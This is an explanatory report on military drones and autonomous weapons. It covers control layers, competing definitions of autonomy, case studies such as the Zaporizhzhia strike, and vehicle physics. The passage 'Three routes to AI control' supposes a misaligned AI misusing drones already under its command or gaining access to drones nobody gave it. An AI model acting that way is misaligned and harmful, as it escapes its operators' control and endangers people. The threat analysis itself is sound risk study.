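# Autonomous weapons, drones and drone swarms, and the risk of an AI system controlling them

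## How uncrewed vehicles are controlled

An uncrewed vehicle, or drone, is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle with no person aboard. An operator steers it from a distance, software steers it, or the two share the work. Surveyors, film crews and search teams use drones, and armies use them on a far larger scale. Russia and Ukraine each build millions a year, most of them small aircraft, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of that war. According to the same paper, a strike with one small drone still takes three to six people, such as a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander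 who decides whether to strike. Software has begun to take over parts of this work, and how far an AI system could come to direct the vehicles depends on which parts software takes over.

### From launch to strike

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a four-propeller aircraft about as wide as a dinner plate. It is called a "first-person-view" (FPV) drone because its pilot wears goggles that show the view from a camera on its nose. The pilot flies it into the target, where it explodes. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, describes his six months on a team that flew these drones in the Donbas.

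A sortie began with a request from higher command. The team prepared a drone, and about one in four had a fault that kept it on the ground. Sometimes the team waited up to half an hour for a free radio frequency, because as many as a dozen teams shared a handful of them. The drone had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation system, which would have estimated its position from measured acceleration and rotation. The pilot steered using the camera, knowledge of the terrain and spoken directions from a navigator, who usually had the same video as well as pictures from reconnaissance drones. Close to the ground, hills and buildings came between the drone and the pilot, so the radio connection began to fail when the pilot needed it most. In the best conditions, a sortie took about 15 minutes from request to impact.

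By Jajcay's count, 43 percent of the sorties his team flew ended with the drone hitting its intended target and exploding. Counting the missions the team had to decline, the success rate was between 20 and 30 percent. Enemy jamming, which drowns out the radio signal, brought down 31 percent of the sorties flown. These figures come from one team in one hard sector. Jajcay uses them to argue that NATO armies should not buy such drones, though he grants that the technology has advanced since he left.

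Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon through the last part of its attack, against a target that someone has already chosen. For NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), reporters watched a test of the Lupynis, a drone from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. A pilot flew it towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road and selected the car on a screen. After a red flash confirmed the lock, the pilot let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. On the battlefield, the software takes over for about the last 500 metres.

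*Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, a Censor.NET report of September 2026, describes a harder trial than the maker's own demonstration. The Ukrainian ministry asked seven companies to hit a moving armoured vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls, and six passed. Passing required two hits in three attempts, so the systems the ministry recommended for purchase may miss one time in three. The ministry also says that hits with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of the year, but gives no starting number.

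### The five layers of control

Both drones depend on the same chain of position sensing, autopilot, onboard computer, control link, and ground station with its command software, though in some cases a person does the job of a missing part. The public documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot for civil drones, describes these parts in plain terms. Cheap attack drones have the same general build but may lack many of PX4's safeguards.

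The rest of the control system relies on position sensing. According to PX4's *Basic Concepts*, the autopilot needs at least a gyroscope, an accelerometer, a compass and a barometer to estimate the vehicle's orientation, heading and height. For automatic flight it also needs a source of global position, usually a satellite receiver. This layer does not set the destination. When the position estimate degrades, the software drops functions one at a time, in the order given in PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. If a pilot is flying, a hovering aircraft switches from holding its position to holding only its height, and if that fails, to staying level. With no pilot, it tries to fly home, then to land where it is, then just to descend. These fallbacks depend on the software detecting the fault. It can usually detect jamming of satellite signals, but it may miss spoofing, in which someone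 sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real.

The autopilot turns an instruction such as "climb" or "go to this point" into motor speeds. It keeps the aircraft stable, and it can take off, land or fly a stored route without a pilot. It also prevents the motors from starting if its checks fail, and an operator can set a virtual fence at which the vehicle holds, turns back or lands. Whoever configures the vehicle can change these limits, and several are off by default. The autopilot carries out any valid command from the pilot, the ground station or the onboard computer without assessing its purpose. If the autopilot fails, no lower-level system takes over, and a four-propeller aircraft falls.

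The onboard computer is a second, more general computer that handles work such as computer vision and sends the autopilot higher-level commands. ArduPilot's *Companion Computers* describes the same split for another family of autopilots, which also runs underwater vehicles. On an FPV drone, this computer is an add-on. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that handles navigation and guides the drone over the last stretch to the target. The Fourth Law sells its guidance modules for $300 a drone, according to Steckler, who also cites a March 2025 CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. It is hard to tell how much of that gain a good crew would see. Jajcay's team, which had no such module, scored 43 percent on a stricter measure that excluded drones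 that arrived but failed to explode.

If the onboard computer stops responding, the PX4 autopilot takes an action that the owner selected in advance. It is worse if the computer keeps working but chooses the wrong object, because the autopilot will fly there just as steadily. One specialist in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, argues for keeping the operator because an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make the drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

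The control link carries commands one way and video and status the other, by radio, satellite or cable, or by sound under water. While the link holds, a person can intervene. What happens when it breaks depends on the vehicle. By default, a civil drone running the PX4 autopilot software waits for a set time so that its operator can notice and take over, then returns, lands or does whatever else its owner has chosen. Most military drones fall from the sky or drift off course, according to CSIS. A drone with terminal guidance carries on and strikes, so jamming the link does not stop it, but its operator can no longer call off the attack. Russia already uses drones and missiles that keep guiding themselves after losing the link, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons", 2026), an investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research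 group, and AIN, a technology outlet.

Another way to avoid radio jamming, while keeping a person in control, is to steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* (2026) credits Russia with developing drones that trail miles of very thin cable for this purpose. Jajcay reports that the cable can snag on obstacles and makes the drone harder to fly, and that a drone with ten kilometres of it cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range.

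A drone crew works from a ground station, which can be simple. The New Republic's *Inside the Lives of Ukraine's Tired, Determined Drone Pilots* follows a reconnaissance unit in January 2025 that hid a van under branches, set up computers in the back, connected a Starlink satellite terminal and raised two antennas. Command software helps to coordinate many crews. Ukraine's system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' chatbot reports, and it helps to keep crews out of one another's way. People use it to decide what to attack, with which vehicle and when. A crew that loses its ground station loses its drone, but a false entry on the shared map could mislead every crew that relies on it, even if all their drones were working properly.

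### Remote control, automation and autonomy

People in this field use the word "autonomous" loosely. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), Ukraine has no formal definition of the word, and its military applies "autonomous systems" to uncrewed vehicles in general. The paper makes a workable distinction between automated systems, which execute steps that people programmed, and autonomous ones, which determine how to achieve a goal.

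Jajcay's FPV drone was remotely controlled, since a person steered it all the way. The Tomahawk cruise missile was automated. From the 1980s, it corrected its course by comparing camera images of the ground with stored pictures, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. Nobody steered it in flight, but people had picked the target and planned the route before launch. Examples of autonomy are newer and less clear-cut. In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reported on a Swedish drone whose software chose and hit a target, though it relied on a map that a person had drawn.

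CSIS in 2026 set a stricter standard for full autonomy, in which a person gives the system a goal and the system plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike it. By that standard, CSIS says, nobody has fielded a fully autonomous system, and Russia's V2U drone has come closest. A few pages later, the same paper contradicts this by saying that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The Week reports that AI is believed to have fully guided the drone that killed three civilians outside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in August 2026, but does not say who believes this. Such claims are hard to check from outside, because a strike on a target that software selected can look exactly like a strike on a target that a pilot selected moments before the link dropped.

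Control can differ between a vehicle's functions. The Lupynis flies under remote control for most of its journey and steers itself at the end, but a person picks its target. From here on, "autonomous weapon" means a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action, although governments and experts dispute where the threshold for autonomy lies.

### Two things called AI

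The Lupynis carries a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, in this case hours of combat footage. This narrow AI recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects and keeps the drone on course towards one of them. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such a system compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand and adjusts the motors or control surfaces, but does not understand the situation as an operator does.

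A general-purpose AI agent pursues varied goals by planning and using software tools. It usually runs on a language model, a program such as Anthropic's Claude that developers train on very large amounts of text. The model receives a goal and proposes a step, a tool such as a search engine or another program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. A drone's ground station could be one of these tools. The PX4 autopilot accepts commands from outside software by design, and it would respond the same way whether a person or an agent had issued them.

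So far, narrow models have run on the drone itself, while language models have mostly gone into command software because small drones have little computing power. Steckler notes that even object-recognition models perform roughly 30 percent worse on such hardware than in the laboratory, and that reasoning models respond too slowly for combat. The US military's command software, the Maven Smart System built by the company Palantir, relied mainly on computer vision until it recently added Claude. According to an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency cited by Steckler, computer vision raised the pace of targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures don't measure how many of the targets were correct. Claude streamlined the work of human operators but was far from being in command.

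Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that his drones are like calculators, and no more likely to rise up than a warehouse of artillery shells. He sells the drones, but he is probably right about the narrow model they use, which has one task and no means of taking up another. The comparison does not apply to an AI agent in the command software, because a single agent there could have the means to assign tasks to many vehicles. Azhnyuk also finds it "not unthinkable" that drones will some day designate their own targets.

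Here, "AI control" means control of a vehicle by an AI system. AI safety researchers often use the term for methods of keeping an AI system in check.

### Three routes to AI control

An AI system could come to control drones in three ways. First, the people in charge may hand over command, all at once or one function at a time, because software works faster than human staff. Maven is an early step in that direction. Second, people may use an AI system to direct drones against others, using their own drones or ones taken from someone else. The AI then does what its user wants, and the danger comes from the user. Third, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend, might act against its operators by misusing drones already under its command or gaining access to drones that nobody gave it. The first way can make the third easier, because an army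 that hands over command for the sake of speed also gives a misaligned system access that it would otherwise have to obtain for itself.

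## What makes a weapon autonomous

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon. Governments have argued over the definition for more than a decade because it determines which weapons need special approval and which a future treaty might restrict. The main definitions come from the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross, and a group of government experts who meet in Geneva. The Red Cross committee promotes the laws of war, and the experts meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on arms such as mines and incendiaries. The three definitions share a general idea but differ on details that determine whether a landmine, a radar-hunting munition or a drone that has lost its radio link counts as autonomous.

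### Three definitions

The American definition appears in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 version describes a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The category includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only targets that a person has selected. The department later dropped "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) regards the definition as essentially the same.

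This version may be replaced. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would keep such a quick rewrite from harming Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in September, and no reliable report of a new text had appeared by early October.

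Since 2021, the Red Cross has described an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description, called a target profile. That person therefore does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

The Geneva group adopted its text by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The draft circulated the day before defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a set of weapons and other parts that, when "operating together", can "identify, select, and engage" a target by force while no human operator steps in. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this a working characterisation and read out how the group understood it. His explanation is recorded in an automatic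 United Nations transcript, so its wording is approximate.

### Where the wording differs

Only the Geneva text includes the word "lethal", which comes from the group's mandate. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers lethal and non-lethal force, and force that is not physical. A drone that found a radio transmitter by itself and jammed it would count, though cyber weapons would not. Even in Geneva, the word does little to limit which weapons count. By January 2026, the chair had deleted the passage that defined it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter that follows the talks. According to his September explanation, a weapon counts because of what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. A manufacturer could not take a drone out of the category by calling it an anti-vehicle weapon.

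The delegations argued longer over what the weapon must do by itself. The American and Red Cross definitions require it to select a target. The Geneva text also requires it to identify one, and this addition was among the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The chair's draft at the time had only "select and engage". Some feared that adding "identify" would narrow the category, since a weapon can react to a signal without identifying anything. A government could then say that its weapon falls outside the definition because it only reacts to signals.

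The chair restored the word "identify" and added a sentence to limit its effect. Under the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a weapon can still be autonomous even if a human has set the parameters of its targets. Without this sentence, almost no weapon would count as autonomous, because someone always has to define what a target looks like before the software can find one.

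That raised the question of how specific a human's instructions must be to count as choosing the target. The chair answered it in an explanation in September. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they give the weapon a class, such as tanks, and it decides which tanks to attack, the weapon is autonomous.

There is less disagreement about "engage". All three definitions require some use of force, which leaves out a drone that only finds targets and reports them. It is less clear whether one machine has to both find and attack the target. The Geneva phrase "operating together" could cover both the command software that picks targets on a server and the drones that fly to them. The American directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so an army could argue that the directive does not cover its command software.

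The definitions describe weapons that act without a human, but separate rules cover how much a human must decide. These rules differ more than the definitions do. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying a level. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these approvals, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects.

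Under the Geneva draft, people can exercise control directly or indirectly, through measures taken before or during an attack. Türkiye's delegate said for the record that this does not mean constant, direct control in every phase. Russia's delegate wants each state to choose its own forms of control, according to the transcript of a later meeting to prepare the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Ukraine goes further in its own rules. Its defence ministry requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe wrote in Salon in September 2026.

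The Red Cross focuses on the target as well as the human's role. In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

For drones, the most important difference between the definitions is whether they depend on what a weapon can do or on how its users intend to use it. The American exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies if a weapon has no mode in which its users intend it to act autonomously. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In the chair's reading of the Geneva text, such a weapon would be autonomous. Capability is a better guide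 to what a weapon might do after its orders or software change, though outsiders can rarely inspect that capability.

### Seven hard cases

The definitions give the following results for seven cases. These are inferences from the wording, and no government or court has ruled on them.

| Case | US directive | Red Cross | Geneva text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Excluded by name | Autonomous | Unclear |
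| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous, with a doubt about use |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Facts disputed | Facts disputed | Facts disputed |
| Ukrainian drone, November 2025 | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| V2U | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| ALMA test, January 2026 | Autonomous | Autonomous | Depends on the map |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Depends on what counts as the target | Depends on who chose the petrol station | Depends on what counts as the target |

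A landmine closely matches the Red Cross description. Someone arms it and leaves, without knowing who will step on it or when. Its sensor is a pressure plate, and its target profile is a weight. The American directive excludes mines by name. The exclusion has a practical reason, since other rules already govern mines, but it makes the boundary depend on the type of weapon. An armed robot that waited beside a road and fired at anything heavy would count as autonomous, while a mine that did the same would not. Under the Geneva text, whether a mine counts depends on whether a pressure plate can "identify" anything.

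The Harpy is a decades-old Israeli munition that flies to an area, circles, listens for enemy radar and dives into the transmitter. All three definitions cover it because its crew knows the area and the kind of target but not which radar it will hit. It needs only a way to recognise radar signals, not a learned model like the one that guides the Lupynis, so a weapon can be autonomous without being intelligent. The Geneva text is harder to apply if a crew launches the Harpy against one radar battery that it has already located. The crew would have chosen a specific group of targets, which suggests that the weapon falls outside the definition, but the weapon's capability would be unchanged, which suggests that it falls inside.

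The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that drones had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020, and it named the Kargu-2 among weapons programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The report does not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone or was in an autonomous mode when it attacked, and the same passage mentions remotely piloted aircraft. Many news reports nevertheless presented this as the first time an autonomous weapon had attacked people. The manufacturer's chief executive said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The disagreement is about the facts, since all three definitions would cover the attack if the software chose the victims, and none would if an operator did.

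Ukrainian claims raise the same difficulty. According to McAuliffe, autonomous quadcopters reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago, but reports that they were preprogrammed cast doubt on whether they chose their own targets. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that chose its targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced it.

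In November 2025, a Ukrainian first-person-view drone lost its link to its pilot and carried on to hit what was probably a Russian tank. McAuliffe reports that an operator had selected the target, so this was a case of terminal guidance. None of the definitions makes this drone autonomous, although nobody was in contact with it when it struck. The 2012 US Department of Defense directive required that an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon that lost its link be unable to attack anything an authorised operator had not already selected. The case would have been harder if the tank had driven behind a similar vehicle and the software had locked on to the wrong one. The drone would then have attacked a target that no person chose, though its designers never intended it to choose targets.

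Russia's V2U is the clearest example of an autonomous weapon among the seven, if Ukrainian analysts have understood it correctly. They examined recovered drones and found a small Nvidia computer suited to running AI software. According to McAuliffe, the drone can recognise objects, track them, navigate and select potential targets from its own camera images. Variants that the Ukrainians recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator's control. That is strong evidence that nobody could intervene after launch, but a crew could still have loaded a description of one particular target beforehand. McAuliffe's account of the V2U's configuration suggests that its instructions were broader, in which case it meets all three definitions.

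The ALMA test in January 2026, the Swedish trial that Amir reported, took place under controlled conditions. How the definitions classify the drone depends partly on the map that a person had drawn for it. If the map marked only the area to search, the person chose the place and the software chose the object, so all three definitions cover the drone. If it marked the objects themselves, the drone was closer to a guided weapon with a list. The Geneva text treats the two cases differently, because a marked group of objects could count as a group that people had determined. The map matters less under the American definition as long as the software made the final selection, though a list of one object would make the drone a semi-autonomous weapon. The trial is a useful test of the definitions because the map limited the drone's freedom without removing it, as most military orders would.

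### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The strike that The Week placed in August happened on 6 July 2026, and the New York Times reported it on 24 August. Yildirim (2026) relayed that report in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* and called the drone "entirely AI-led". It was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. Several experts told the New York Times that an experimental AI system, not a human commander, had made the final decision to strike.

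In McAuliffe's account, by contrast, people selected the petrol station as the target area, and the software then picked the exact point to hit. She describes this as less comprehensive autonomous targeting than the V2U's. Neither account is first-hand, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike.

Yildirim reports that Ukrainian officials concluded the drone was fully autonomous after finding an Nvidia computer in the wreckage. Nvidia identified it as a Jetson Orin module, which it sells to students, developers and start-ups. A computer like that could run software that searches a city for targets or software that follows a target a person has picked, so finding it does not show whether the drone was fully autonomous. The programs and mission instructions stored on it would be much better evidence.

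The two accounts may also be compatible. People could have sent the drone to the petrol station, and software could have chosen the tanks and completed the attack without human approval. The experts' statement about the final decision would then be true of the last stage, but "entirely AI-led" would be an overstatement because people would have chosen the place.

If McAuliffe's account is right, whether the drone was autonomous under the American directive depends on what the target was. If it was the petrol station, the drone was semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target and the software only chose which part to hit, as a guided missile might choose the weakest side of an armoured vehicle. If the station was an area and the tanks were the targets, the drone was autonomous, because the software selected them. McAuliffe's phrase "target area" fits both readings.

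The Geneva text has the same problem. People who picked one petrol station chose something specific, much like the formation in the chair's example, while people who sent a drone to find fuel tanks somewhere on a site gave it a class of objects. The Red Cross description gives a firmer answer, because the people who launched the drone knew which site it would attack and roughly when. On McAuliffe's account, the drone was therefore closer to a guided weapon. If the software had chosen the petrol station itself, the drone would have been autonomous under all three definitions.

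Whether the drone counts as autonomous would matter under the rules the Red Cross proposes. A petrol station is not military by nature, although it can become a lawful target if an army uses it in a way that makes an effective contribution to military action. Under the proposal, an autonomous weapon could not attack it even then. If people chose the station, the ordinary laws of war would apply to their decision, including the duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions. The drone's classification does not explain the three deaths, though. It never reached the tanks, and nothing in either account suggests that a person or a program had selected the people it killed. Whoever sent an experimental explosive drone to a petrol station in a city risked killing bystanders, however the drone chose its aim point.

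### Which definition works best

The Red Cross description sorts these cases best. It separates the Harpy and the V2U from the drone of November 2025 by what the person launching the weapon knew, not by the maker's label or how advanced the software is. It also works best for Zaporizhzhia, where the other definitions depend on how large a "target" can be. However, it also covers landmines, so it does not single out new or especially dangerous weapons. It needs separate rules about what such weapons may attack, which the Red Cross proposes. The Geneva distinction between a group that people picked and a class that software searches is a useful addition because it applies directly to the instructions people give to drones.

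Each of the definitions leaves part of the boundary arbitrary. No rule sets how large a site can be before choosing it no longer counts as choosing a target. A petrol station is small enough to count as one object, a port probably isn't, and a railway yard is hard to place. The delay between choosing a target and striking it creates a similar problem. A pilot who selects a tank seconds before the link breaks is acting on current information, but a crew that picks a vehicle before a flight of several hours is relying on it still being there and on nobody else having moved in beside it.

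The definitions also set no minimum amount of human attention. An AI system could search for targets, rank them and assign a drone to each, while a person glanced at each attack and clicked to approve it. That click would be a human intervention, so the drones would not count as autonomous weapons. Without the click, all three definitions could cover the same system, even if the person had never rejected one of its choices.

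## What uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles can do

Software that controls an armed vehicle can attack only targets the vehicle can reach. Some drones carry a small explosive charge a few kilometres and cost less than many phones, while the largest uncrewed submarines can stay at sea for months with several tonnes of cargo. These differences come mostly from how a vehicle stores energy and what it uses that energy for.

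### Aircraft

The smallest military drones in wide use are quadcopters, which have four propellers and run on batteries. Soldiers use camera models such as the Chinese DJI Mavic to watch the enemy, and FPV drones to strike. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* draws on Molloy's interviews with 38 soldiers, officials and industry specialists for the Australian Army's research centre. One interviewee said that an off-the-shelf Mavic can fly 3 kilometres, and that modified ones reach 15 kilometres and return if nobody jams them.

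A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (May 2026). The fibre-optic version has become much more expensive because a 50-kilometre spool of cable, which used to cost around $300, now costs around $2,500.

Larger one-way attack drones also destroy themselves on the target, but they have wings and fly much farther. The Hornet, from a company owned by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, has a range of up to 200 kilometres and costs around $5,000. Russia's Lancet X-51 has a similar range and warhead but costs around $68,000. The best known is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia now mass-produces. Analysts usually credit it with a range of about 2,000 kilometres and a warhead of about 50 kilograms, though versions differ. Russia launched about 55,000 one-way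 attack drones in 2025, according to Sandboxx's *In 2025 Russia launched five times more drones against Ukraine*. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that someone loaded before launch, so it is not an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions in the previous section.

Long-endurance aircraft are the size of a light aeroplane and return after a mission. A crew flies the American MQ-9 Reaper over a satellite link, often from another continent, to watch an area and fire missiles. According to Task & Purpose, it can stay up for more than 24 hours, and prices range from $16 million in a 2020 contract announcement to $28 million in a congressional estimate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026) gives $30–50 million, depending on sensors and weapons. The estimates probably cover different equipment.

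Jet-powered escorts, or "loyal wingmen", are newer. They accompany crewed fighters and carry missiles or sensors, and commanders can send them on missions they would consider too dangerous for a pilot. The US Air Force flew two prototypes in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, wanted each to cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35 fighter. In a November 2025 test, Turkey's Kızılelma fired a radar-guided missile at a target beyond visual range.

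### Underwater vehicles

An underwater glider moves without a propeller by using a small pump to make itself slightly heavier, then slightly lighter, than the surrounding water. Its wings turn the slow sinking and rising into forward movement. It travels at about one kilometre an hour, so a strong current can carry it backwards, but in 2009 a Rutgers University glider crossed the Atlantic in 221 days. Oceanographers use gliders to measure temperature and salinity, and navies use the same measurements to predict how far sound will travel.

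Torpedo-sized underwater vehicles use propellers to follow planned tracks above the seabed, which they search with sonar for mines, wrecks or damaged cables. The American manufacturer HII advertises a range of about 500 kilometres and an endurance of 110 hours for one such vehicle, the REMUS 620.

Extra-large underwater vehicles can carry cargo across an ocean. Boeing's Orca, which the US Navy wants for laying mines, is about 26 metres long with its cargo section. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, reported in September 2022 that the programme was at least three years late and $242 million, or 64 percent, over its original estimate. Australia chose a smaller vehicle, Anduril's Ghost Shark, and in September 2025 announced a five-year contract worth A$1.7 billion to build, maintain and develop a fleet. Australia has not published the vehicle's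 range or payload.

| Vehicle | Range and endurance | Payload | Cost of one | Known numbers | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV quadcopter | Usually 10–20 km, under half an hour | A few kg | From $350 | Ukraine built 4.5 million in 2025 | Cost: The Kyiv Independent, May 2026. Output: Molloy, 2026. Rest: common estimates |
| Hornet | Up to 200 km | 5 kg | About $5,000 | Not published | The Kyiv Independent, May 2026 |
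| Shahed-136 | About 2,000 km, about 10 hours | About 50 kg | $35,000 or more | Russia launched 55,000 one-way drones of all types in 2025 | Cost: The Kyiv Independent, May 2026. Launches: Sandboxx, for 2025. Rest: common estimates |
| MQ-9 Reaper | About 1,850 km, over 24 hours | About 1,700 kg | $16–50 million | About 185 before the Iran war, at least 45 lost by August 2026 | Endurance and lower price: Task & Purpose. Upper price and numbers: The Philadelphia Inquirer, August 2026. Rest: US Air Force |
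| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | Over 1,300 km out and back | Air-to-air missiles | Goal of roughly $20–30 million | Prototypes | US Air Force, 2023–2025 |
| Ocean glider | 7,400 km in 221 days | Sensors | Over $100,000 | Hundreds at least | Crossing: Rutgers University, 2009. Rest: common estimates |
| REMUS 620 | About 500 km, 110 hours | Sensors | Not published | Not published | HII, 2022 |
| Orca | Up to 12,000 km, months | About 8 tonnes | Over $100 million | Five ordered, plus a test vehicle | Range and payload: Boeing, for the prototype. Cost: Government Accountability Office, 2022 |
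| Ghost Shark | Not published | Not published | Not published | Dozens planned | Australian government, September 2025 |

### Weight in the air

A quadcopter must push air downwards all the time to stay up, even when it is going nowhere. The least power that this takes is

*P* = √(*W*³ / 2ρ*A*),

where *W* is the weight of the aircraft, ρ the density of the air and *A* the area that the propellers sweep. Power therefore rises faster than weight. If a drone picks up a load equal to its own weight, it needs 2.8 times the power, and the same battery lasts about a third as long.

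A drone's flight time grows more slowly than its battery size, because the drone has to lift the battery. If the battery is half the drone's weight, doubling it doubles the stored energy but makes the drone 50 percent heavier. Hovering then takes 84 percent more power, so the drone can hover only about 9 percent longer.

A kilogram of petrol holds around 12,000 watt-hours of energy, against 200 to 250 for a good lithium-ion battery, so even an engine that wastes three quarters of its fuel gets more than ten times as much useful work out of each kilogram. A winged aircraft also needs thrust of only perhaps a tenth of its weight, while a hovering one needs thrust equal to its full weight. The Shahed has both a petrol engine and wings, so it can fly 2,000 kilometres despite being cheap. But it can't hover at a window or search a trench, and defenders can hear its engine.

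### Speed under water

A submerged vehicle floats at its chosen depth, so it uses almost no energy to stay up. It uses its energy to push through water, which is about 800 times as dense as air. Drag grows with the square of speed, and power is drag multiplied by speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power.

The computer, sonar and other electronics also draw a steady amount of power, *H*, however fast the vehicle goes. With stored energy *E* and speed *v*, the endurance is *E* / (*H* + *kv*³), where *k* depends on the vehicle's size and shape. Most of the energy goes to the electronics at very low speeds and to overcoming drag at high speeds, so the vehicle travels farthest at an intermediate speed, where propulsion uses half as much power as the electronics. Doubling that speed cuts endurance to 30 percent and range to 60 percent of their values at that speed, and tripling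 it cuts endurance to about a tenth.

This is why long-range underwater vehicles go at about walking pace. They could carry more energy as fuel, but engines need oxygen. The Orca runs on batteries while submerged and has to come up for air to run the diesel generator that recharges them. An uncrewed submarine can reach a distant harbour, but it can't chase a warship for long, and its operators have to send it days or weeks ahead.

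### Why an operator cannot fly a submarine like a drone

An FPV pilot needs a continuous video signal. Radio cannot carry one to a submerged vehicle, because seawater conducts electricity and a radio wave loses its energy to the currents it sets up in the water. The wave fades to 37 percent of its strength at a depth of roughly 250/√*f* metres, where *f* is its frequency in hertz. At 10,000 hertz this is 2.5 metres. Wi-Fi and satellite signals, at billions of hertz, fade within about a centimetre, which also rules out satellite navigation under water.

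Lower radio frequencies reach deeper underwater but carry less data. Until 2004, the US Navy sent messages to deep submarines from transmitters in Wisconsin and Michigan with antennas tens of kilometres long. Sending three letters took about 15 minutes, and submarines could not reply on the same system.

Sound travels much farther in water than radio or light, so most wireless underwater links use it. It is slow, at about 1,500 metres a second, so a message sent 10 kilometres and its reply take more than 13 seconds in total. Water absorbs high-pitched sound quickly, leaving only a narrow band of frequencies for long distances, and echoes from the surface and the seabed blur the signal. Engineers use a rule of thumb that the data rate in kilobits per second multiplied by the distance in kilometres comes to about 40. At 10 kilometres, that allows about 4 kilobits a second, so a 500-kilobyte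 photograph would take nearly 17 minutes to send. Live video needs a data rate hundreds of times higher. Transmitting also reveals the vehicle to anyone listening.

An underwater vehicle can send video to its operator through a cable, which ties it to a ship or shore, or by light, which works over tens of metres in clear water. Otherwise it has to raise an antenna above the surface. Without a cable, an operator can send a distant submerged vehicle a short order, such as "return", but cannot steer it past an obstacle or look at a target before an attack, so either people make those decisions before launch or software makes them.

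### Combat in Ukraine

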